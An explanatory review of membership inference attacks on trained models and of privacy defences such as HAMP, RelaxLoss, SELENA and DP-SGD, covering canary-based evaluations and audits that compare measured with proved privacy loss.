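- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. Its designers did not intend it as a defence, but a standard attack can make it look like one.

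RelaxLoss is a direct test of the loss formula, because Chen and colleagues designed it to shrink the gap between training and test loss that Yeom and colleagues had linked to membership inference. It shrank the gap on CIFAR-10 and cut the AUC of a loss-threshold attack from 0.84 to 0.57. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their imitation models with RelaxLoss. The defence reduced the accuracy of the best such attack from 87% to 56% on one type of network, but only from 81% to 68% on another.

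### How HAMP hid one signal and left another

HAMP shows most clearly how a defence can block an attack without removing the leak. Suppose a user submits a photograph of a cat.

1. The network's real answer is cat 85%, frog 10%, dog 5%.
2. HAMP also runs the network on random pixels and gets three other numbers: 50%, 30% and 20%.
3. It puts these numbers in the order of the real answer and returns cat 50%, frog 30%, dog 20%.
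4. LiRA looks at the confidence in the true label. That number now comes from random pixels, and only the label's rank still depends on the photograph. LiRA identifies just 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.
5. A different attacker submits 18 versions of the photograph, some mirrored and some shifted by four pixels, and notes each time whether the top label is right. HAMP never changes the order of the labels, so the attacker gets the same 18 results as without the scrambling.
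6. The attacker does the same with imitation models and learns which patterns of right and wrong answers point to a member. Models tend to recognise more versions of a photograph they trained on.

Aerni and colleagues designed this attack, which identified nearly three times as many members as LiRA. But Chen and Pattabiraman had already tried attacks of this kind, so the choice of attack explains only part of the difference between the two evaluations. Most of the rest comes from which records the evaluators counted.

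### Standing in for the most exposed record

Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how much an attack's average success can understate the risk to individual images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck" and a boat on land.

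Training 20,000 models for each defence would take too much compute, so the researchers trained 64 and tested the attack on canaries, which are records that the defence was likely to expose. They made the canaries from 500 images and put each one in the training data of half the models. The other 49,500 images were in the training data of every model. Each model served in turn as the target, and the attacker used the other 63 as imitation models. This gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means 16 wrong guesses.

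Canaries must not make one another easier to learn. A model trained on 500 pictures of boats on land could learn the general pattern instead of memorising each picture. Random wrong labels avoid this because they can't be predicted from the other images. On undefended models, 500 mislabelled images were nearly as exposed as the single worst image, while the 500 naturally most exposed images averaged only 63%.

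Self-supervised training ignores labels, so its canaries were ImageNet pictures, each from a different category. The canaries for SELENA were mislabelled images, each with a duplicate. The table shows the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Test accuracy | LiRA on ordinary images | Best attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
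| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation looks safest of the five defences on ordinary images but is second worst on canaries. For this method and for RelaxLoss, both columns use the standard LiRA attack, so the whole increase comes from measuring leakage on canaries instead of averaging over ordinary images. RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, so the model can still fit one mislabelled image far better than it would have without training on it.

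With MoCo, the rate depended on both the attack and the records. An attack that compares the outputs for two altered versions of a picture raised the rate on ordinary images from 2.0% to 3.6% when the attacker could only send queries. The rate reached 23.6% when the attacker had the part of the network trained without labels, and 65.0% on canaries. Some of the increase therefore came from giving the attacker more access, rather than from using the same access better.

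The canary rates are estimates of the risk to the most exposed person, because nobody trained thousands of copies of each defended model to measure that risk directly. All the experiments use the same set of small photographs. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) has since used 500 canaries and 64 models to test undefended training, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD.

### A correct proof about one query

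SELENA came with a proof that its 25 models together reveal nothing about a record's membership to someone who queries them only on that record, because the output for that query comes only from models that were not trained on the record.

The final model, however, learns from their outputs on every training image. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of a bird, the first mislabelled "airplane" and the second labelled correctly. For the second photograph, SELENA uses only models that weren't trained on it, but some of them were trained on the first. Those models may output "airplane", and the final model then learns the mistake.

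Aerni and colleagues tested this explanation directly on the 25 models. Querying them on the mislabelled images did no better than guessing, as the proof predicts, but querying them on each image's nearest neighbour did considerably better. Against the final model, LiRA identified 13.8% of mislabelled images without an added duplicate and 52.7% of those with one. The second figure is close to half because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When the duplicates were always included, the rate was 99.7%.

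SELENA's designers had thought near-duplicates with different labels unlikely in practice, but CIFAR-10 contains several. The proof is still correct, but it only bounds leakage from one way of querying the models, and this leak occurs in a different way.

### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

The earlier evaluations compared their defences with weak DP-SGD baselines, which made the defences look better. None used a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Chen and Pattabiraman, for instance, used DP-SGD at ε = 4, which lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on average across their data sets.

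Aerni and colleagues argue that when DP-SGD is compared with a defence that offers no guarantee, it is fair to give up DP-SGD's guarantee too and choose its noise level for accuracy. Chen and colleagues had already done this when they evaluated RelaxLoss. They found that DP-SGD was generally the strongest of the rival defences, but less accurate than RelaxLoss at the same level of measured leakage. Aerni and colleagues added newer techniques to DP-SGD, such as using several altered copies of each image at every step, and it then did better than RelaxLoss. At about 88% accuracy, the attack identified 2.7% of canaries under DP-SGD and 28.5% under HAMP, the best of the other defences.

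The guarantee cannot explain this result, because the two DP-SGD models in the table have ε of about 3,600 and 180 million, and either value allows an attacker to be right practically every time. Something else in the training protects the canaries, plausibly the cap on each record's gradient, but the study did not test the cap without the noise.

With even less noise, DP-SGD reached 91.8% accuracy, but the attack identified 63.2% of canaries. SELENA was more accurate than this version and leaked less. The low leakage figures for DP-SGD come from LiRA and three kinds of canary, so a better attack could reveal more leakage, as with HAMP's first results. However, Aerni and colleagues knew of no stronger attack on a finished DP-SGD model. The same caution applies to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), in which an extra defence lowered the measured leakage further.

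### An attack pushed to chance

Near-duplicates with the same label can hide a record, unlike the conflicting-label near-duplicates that exposed one in SELENA. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with and without eight slightly altered copies of each of 48 target images, and separately varied whether the target itself was in the data.

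They then attacked the 24 most exposed targets, using imitation models that had also trained on the copies. At a false positive rate of 1%, a version of LiRA identified 24% of members when there were no copies. With copies it identified 1%, which is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53 for other versions of LiRA, for an unrelated attack, and for an attack that queried the model on the copies themselves.

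A model trained on copies of the target image learns little more from the target itself. However, an attacker could tell whether the copies were in the training data with an AUC of 0.69, even when the target was absent. Adding more copies made the exact image harder to detect but made it easier to detect the group.

Whether anyone is safer therefore depends on whose records the near-duplicates are. If they are nine scans of the same patient, an attacker who can't tell which scans the hospital used may still learn that the patient was in the data. A differential privacy guarantee of ε per scan would weaken to 9ε for that patient, but it would still limit how much an attacker could learn about whether the patient was included.

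Liu and colleagues call their explanation "not a security proof" and do not claim immunity to future attacks. They prove a limit for attackers who query the model many times, but only if the random errors in the answers are independent of one another. An attacker might cancel out errors that the answers share. The attacks they built to do this failed, which is evidence but not proof. Their theoretical model also made a wrong prediction. Copies with a conflicting label make the target easier to detect, and the model implied that this effect would eventually shrink as the copies multiplied, but it levelled off.

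The hiding effect doesn't carry over to language models, which keep a trace of the exact text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, on news articles. An attacker could detect the exact passage with an AUC of 0.75, even with near-duplicates in the data. But an attacker who used LiRA without allowing for near-duplicates, at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, misclassified 99.7% of absent passages as members if their near-duplicates were present.

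### The case that membership attacks rarely matter

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that developers often sacrifice accuracy to stop attacks that would seldom harm anyone. It holds that an attack is a real threat only if five conditions are met together:

1. A correct guess reveals something sensitive. To be certain of a hidden attribute, the attacker needs training data that cover the whole population, and no two people who match on the known fields but differ on the hidden one. What the attacker already knows must also be plausible.
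2. The model doesn't overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
3. The model is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
4. The attack finds some members with almost no false positives, and its precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.
5. The attack is affordable. An attack that needs two or more extra models counts as expensive.

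None of the 61 combinations of attack and data set, which covered 13 published attacks, met the last four conditions. Only 16 met the precision condition. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, seven had a target model that was both competitive and not overfitted.

Some of these conditions do provide a response to Aerni and colleagues. Pictures of frogs and trucks aren't sensitive, and an attack with 63 imitation models takes a lot of computation by this standard, although the attacker can reuse those models for many targets. The accuracy condition also rules out every model in the table above, since it requires about 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and even the undefended model falls just short. But this condition is little help in choosing between defences, because it excludes most models whose developers gave up accuracy for privacy.

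Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the attack's success. Models trained with SELENA and data-free distillation were more than 90% accurate on new images, so the gap between their training and test accuracy was less than 10 points, yet the attack still identified more than half of the canaries.

The precision condition provides evidence for both sides. With one member in ten candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack needs a true positive rate of about 17% to reach 95% precision. LiRA on ordinary images falls short of that rate for every method in the table, which is consistent with the review. On canaries, the attacks exceed it for all five defences, with a precision of 97% against HAMP and 99% against RelaxLoss. Against the two DP-SGD models, their precision is only 75% and 91%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision against HAMP would fall to 74%.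 The false accusations in the news experiment further support the doubts about reliability raised in the review.

The review's broadest argument is what it calls the membership paradox. If the training data are only a sample of the population, people can plausibly deny being in it, and an attacker can't be certain of their hidden attributes. If the data cover everyone, membership reveals nothing new. The argument works well for an attribute such as income, but less well when membership is itself the secret, as in a data set from an addiction clinic. The review accepts that inferring membership can violate privacy in such cases. A confident "member" verdict reveals that someone was treated, even if the clinic sees only a small share of all patients.

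The review advises developers to check whether their data could reveal anything sensitive and, if not, to leave out protections that reduce accuracy. It notes that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in medicine, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. Patients with rare diseases are also likely to have unusual records, so the patients whom a less accurate model would harm most may also be the easiest for an attacker to identify.

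## Experiments that measure the gap between proved limits and the best known attacks

The best known attacks on models trained with DP-SGD usually succeed far less often than the proved limits allow. Researchers measure this gap with audits, in which they use an attack's results to calculate a lower bound on ε and compare it with the ε from the proof.

### From error counts to a lower limit on ε

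A typical audit goes as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a training set and a canary that the model is likely to memorise, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
2. The auditor trains many models with the canary and equally many without it.
3. The auditor computes a score for each model, such as its loss on the canary, and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold.
4. The auditor counts the errors and works out how high the true error rates could plausibly be, usually with the Clopper–Pearson formula for confidence intervals.
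5. The auditor converts these pessimistic error rates into a value of ε.

The last step rearranges the inequality that limits the true positive rate (TPR) for a given false positive rate (FPR):

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack answers "member" for 300 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and for 10 of 1,000 trained without it. If we ignore sampling error, these rates give ε ≥ 3.4. But with 95% confidence intervals, the true positive rate could be as low as 27.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the audit establishes only ε ≥ 2.7.

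The number of models also limits the ε an audit can establish. If an attack makes no errors on 200 models of each kind, the same intervals still allow error rates of up to 1.8%, so the audit can't establish an ε above about 4.0. With 10,000 models of each kind, the limit is about 7.9. An audit with a few hundred models would therefore fall short of a proved ε of 8 even if the attack never failed.

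Auditors often avoid the cap by assuming the trade-off curve has the shape that Gaussian noise produces. One pair of error rates then determines the whole curve, and the perfect attack on 200 models of each kind gives ε ≈ 26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Many auditors also choose the threshold that gives the highest ε and report that ε from the same models, which favours thresholds that did well by luck.

These shortcuts can change the measured ε substantially. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports an audit of MNIST digit classifiers with a proved ε of 10. The measured ε was 3.71 with both shortcuts, but 0.18 when the researchers chose the threshold on half of the models, tested it on the other half and assumed no particular curve. Annamalai and colleagues found that some published audits report no confidence intervals and others report invalid ones. Most of the measured values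 below rely on at least one shortcut, so they are closer to estimates than to proven minimums.

### When the attacker sees every step

Audits nearly match the proved bound when the attacker sees every intermediate model, as the standard proof assumes. *Adversary Instantiation* reported a near match in 2021 using a training set designed to make the canary stand out, and some of the same researchers reported one with ordinary training data in 2023.

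In the 2023 audit, the attacker inserted a crafted gradient instead of a record into training and looked for it in each update. Each step served as a separate test, so two training runs provided enough observations. The auditor combined the results the same way the proof adds up the privacy loss.

So if attacks on a finished model do much worse, the cause must be the attack itself or some difference between the attacker the proof assumes and the one in the experiment.

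To save compute, several groups plant many canaries in a single model and count how many the attacker classifies correctly, but these audits are less precise. Even when the attacker could insert crafted gradients and see every intermediate model, the best such audit in the review by Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of about 4.5, compared with a proved ε of 8.

### Predicting what the final model leaks

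Developers usually release only the final model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quick rule for predicting how much it leaks. The rule assumes the loss is linear in the weights, so each record's gradient stays constant throughout training. Real networks don't behave this way, but the strongest attacks do best when the canary's gradient stays constant and doesn't depend on the other records.

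Under this assumption, the final weights depend only on the starting weights and the sum of all the gradients and noise. An attacker who knows the other records' contributions can subtract them. In units of the cap C, what remains after T steps is one of two things:

- Without the canary, it is pure noise with standard deviation σ√T.
- With the canary, it is the same noise plus the number of batches that contained the canary. That number follows a binomial distribution with T trials and probability q.

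The rule's prediction is the ε needed to cover the difference between these two distributions. It is never higher than the standard ε, and it can be much lower when the canary enters few batches. Suppose training has 10,000 steps with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, so the canary enters about ten batches. In each of those steps, it shifts the update by 1, which is two standard deviations of the noise, and an attacker who sees every step can look for these shifts. In the final model, the ten shifts add up to 10, but the noise has a standard deviation of 50, so the total shift is a fifth of a standard deviation.

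If every record takes part in every step, the rule and the standard calculation agree on a total shift of √T/σ standard deviations.

#### Tests on images and text

Steinke and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each experiment they trained 512 models with the canary and 512 without it. Their main model had a test accuracy of 79% and a standard ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

One attack used a crafted gradient with a single non-zero coordinate and measured how far the final weights had moved in that direction. Another planted an image and measured the model's loss on it. Both attacks fell well short of the rule's prediction when the rest of the training set consisted of real photographs. The planted image worked better than the crafted gradient, although the crafted gradient had worked better in earlier audits where every training step was visible.

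The strength of the attacks depended heavily on the other records. Replacing the real photographs with blank images strengthened the planted-image attack. When all the other gradients were zero, the crafted gradient gave a measured ε close to the predicted value, except in very short runs. This test needs no real training, so the researchers could run it 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without.

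They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations. The canaries were tokens from the model's vocabulary that never appeared in the conversations. The attacker compared the numbers that represent those tokens inside the model before and after fine-tuning. This experiment used 128 models with the canary and 128 without.

| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Rule's prediction | Measured ε |
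|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

In the first Gemma 2 row, the standard proof allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 3,000. The rule predicts a factor of about 400, and the attack demonstrated a factor of about 8. Steinke and colleagues did not search for the best canaries for language models, so better canaries might reveal more leakage.

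Smaller batches sharply raise the standard ε but hardly affect measured leakage or model quality. Steinke and colleagues conclude that private training may not need the very large batches that current practice recommends. However, a developer who follows this advice with Gemma 2 raises the proved ε from 8 to 26, and the rule that justifies doing so doesn't always hold.

### Training runs that remember every step

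Steinke and colleagues constructed several cases where the rule underestimates leakage. The mildest involve a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. If the penalty erases the previous weights at every step, the final model reflects only the last step. With some settings, that one step leaks more than the rule predicts for the whole run. A developer can correct for this by using the highest leakage the rule predicts for any number of steps up to the actual number.

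With a penalty that halves the weights at each step, the true ε can exceed even the corrected prediction, because the penalty shrinks the old noise as well as the canary's old contributions. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rule predicts ε = 2.22, but the true value is at least 2.27. Across the settings that Steinke and colleagues tried, the excess was at most 3%.

Their most damaging example needs no penalty but uses a malicious training set. Whenever the canary is in a batch, it changes a weight reserved for that step. The gradients of the other records then push that weight to a large positive value if it suggests that the canary was present, and to a large negative value otherwise. They also cancel noise in the weights reserved for later steps. The final model therefore shows, for every step, whether the canary seemed to be present, and the measured ε matches the standard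 bound.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) achieves the same result by changing only the loss function. An attacker who sees every step would calculate how many times more likely each update is with the canary than without it, then add up the logarithms of these ratios. The new loss function makes training do this calculation and store the running total in the weights. The final model then reveals as much about the canary as all the intermediate models together, and the audit again matches the proved ε.

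The DP-SGD guarantee covers every loss function, including this one, so no theorem can show that hiding intermediate models improves privacy for all of them. Researchers have proved that it does for some smooth, bowl-shaped losses, but the losses of deep neural networks don't have that shape.

### When hiding the steps helps

In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), Cebere, Bellet and Papernot studied both ordinary neural networks and constructed losses. They let the attacker choose a sequence of gradients before training. Each gradient had the maximum length and pointed along a single weight, and the attacker later checked how far that weight had moved. The attacker also knew which records were in each batch, so any privacy benefit could come only from hiding the intermediate models, not from random sampling.

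When the crafted gradient was added at all 250 steps of training on CIFAR-10, the ε measured from the final model alone matched the proved ε. A mislabelled photograph gave a much lower measured ε. In a large network, the real records barely move any one weight, so the attack can use almost any weight, but in a network with only 68 weights, the attacker had to simulate training first and pick the weight that moved least.

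The researchers then inserted the crafted gradient only every fifth step and made training five times as long. The proved ε stayed the same because the gradient still entered 250 steps, but the measured ε fell below it. The gap grew when they inserted the gradient every 25th step. Noise from the steps in between builds up in the final model, but the proof does not count this noise as added privacy because the other records might preserve the canary's effect.

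To test this, Cebere and colleagues designed a worst case in which the model has a single weight. The canary is used only in the first training step. After that, the other records push the weight further toward values that indicate the canary was present, or toward values that indicate it was absent.

How well this works depends on the batch size. Each record can contribute at most C, so a batch of B records can contribute up to BC, while the noise has size σC. With 16 records and σ = 1, the maximum total contribution is 16 times the size of the noise, and the first step's result survives. With one record and σ = 8, the noise is eight times the maximum contribution and obscures much of the signal.

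When batches were large enough relative to the noise, the final model leaked as much after 25 steps as after the first, so hiding the intermediate models gave no benefit. When batches were small, the measured leakage fell at first but then levelled off above zero, whereas with a constant gradient it would have kept falling towards zero. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches and so misses the possible benefit of small ones.

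A batch of 512 with σ = 2 is far into the large-batch range. For such a run, a proof that ignores the shape of the loss can't give a tighter upper bound on leakage when the training steps are hidden. But real records are unlikely to interact as they do in the worst case, so an ordinary network may still leak less than the worst case.

### A filter that defeats the audits

The lowest measured values come from removing suspicious records during training. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient and permanently drops the five highest-scoring records in each class after every pass through the data. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

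The filter leaves the proved ε unchanged because each score depends only on the record itself and on a model that is already private. Suppose one data set has records with scores of 9, 7 and 5, and another has the same records plus a canary with a score of 10. Dropping the highest-scoring record from each leaves 7 and 5 in the first and 9, 7 and 5 in the second. The filtered sets still differ by only one record, so the noise in the next step hides the difference as well as it would without the filter.

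With a proved ε of 10 and a blank image as the canary, the filter lowered the measured ε on MNIST from 3.71 to 0 in an audit using 400 models, and from 4.01 to 0.09 in one using 1,000. Accuracy on new images dropped from 98.6% to 97.9%. The filter also reduced leakage for mislabelled images and for images altered to mislead the model, though one mislabelled MNIST canary still gave a measured ε of 0.69. It was less effective for a group of 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, lowering the measured ε for the whole group only from 3.54 to 2.67.

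The researchers offer two readings. Either the filtered training truly leaks less than the proof allows, or current audits have a blind spot.

Some evidence supports the first reading. The filter often removes the canary before the model can memorise it. The researchers tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter still removed it, on average within about the first 17 of 100 training passes. They also checked whether filtering exposed other records instead, and found that none of the remaining MNIST images was nearly as exposed as the canary had been without the filter.

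Other experiments suggest that the filter can fail against groups of gradients. In one, an attacker who could insert gradients directly planted 500 copies of a gradient just below the filter's threshold. The measured ε for the group was 27.26 with or without the filter, which is about the highest value an audit with 200 models of each kind can produce. In another attack, 500 gradients pointed one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointed the opposite way, so they cancelled out. The filter removed only the larger ones and exposed the rest, which raised the measured ε from 4.43 to 27.26. These values are for whole groups, so they don't contradict a proved ε of 10 for one record. The researchers could not reproduce the second attack with ordinary training records.

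An audit can measure a value of 0 even when information leaked. If an attack flags 11 of 200 models trained with the canary and 1 of 200 trained without it, the raw rates give an estimate of ε ≈ 2.4, but the audit would report approximately zero after allowing for chance.

The filter also selects unusual records, and auditors choose canaries because they are unusual, so both the filter and the audit could miss a record that leaks without producing a large gradient. The filter can also protect people by leaving out their data. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every image from minority groups that made up about 0.5% of their class.

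### Telling the causes apart

A gap between the proved and measured ε can have several causes. A single audit can't distinguish between them, but changing one part of the experiment at a time can help.

The clearest way to test whether an attack is weak is to keep the trained models and change only the attack. Yoon, Jeung and No did this in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024). They adjusted the pixels of another image until its loss best separated models trained with the canary from those trained without it, then measured the loss on that image instead of on the canary. They designed the image on one set of models and tested it on another. On MNIST with a proved ε of 10, the measured ε rose from 4.385 to 4.914, so at least that part of the original gap was due to the attack.

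| Possible cause | What to change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | The attack, on the same kind of models | Yoon and colleagues raised the measured ε from 4.4 to 4.9 |
| Too few models | The number of training runs | Going from 400 to 1,000 unfiltered MNIST models raised it from 3.71 to 4.01 |
| Weaker attacker | Access to intermediate models | Crafted gradients among real data nearly matched the bound with access and fell well short without it |
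| Easier data | The other training records | Steinke and colleagues came close to their rule's prediction with zero gradients, and matched the standard bound with malicious records |
| Loose proof | The data and loss, searching for any case that reaches the bound | Annamalai found one for the final model, so the bound is tight across all losses |

These tests are better at confirming a cause than at ruling one out, because a stronger attack may always exist. Hiding the intermediate models may also weaken the available attacks without removing much of the information they could have used. Audits usually assume that the attacker knows the other training records, so they don't measure the extra protection that some proofs establish against attackers who know less.

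A loose proof is the hardest cause of the gap to confirm, because if no attack reaches the bound, only a better proof can show that the bound was too high. That proof would have to assume something about ordinary data or networks that rules out the constructions of Annamalai and of Steinke and colleagues.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 8, the experiments leave most of the gap unexplained. Under the linear rule, hiding the intermediate models accounts for the drop from 8 to 6.3, but only if the network behaves as the rule assumes. The remaining drop, from 6.3 to the measured 1.7, could occur because real photographs mask the canary or because the attack misses information still present in the weights. The tests with blank images and zero gradients show that the other records matter, but they don't show how much the best possible attack could learn when those records are real.
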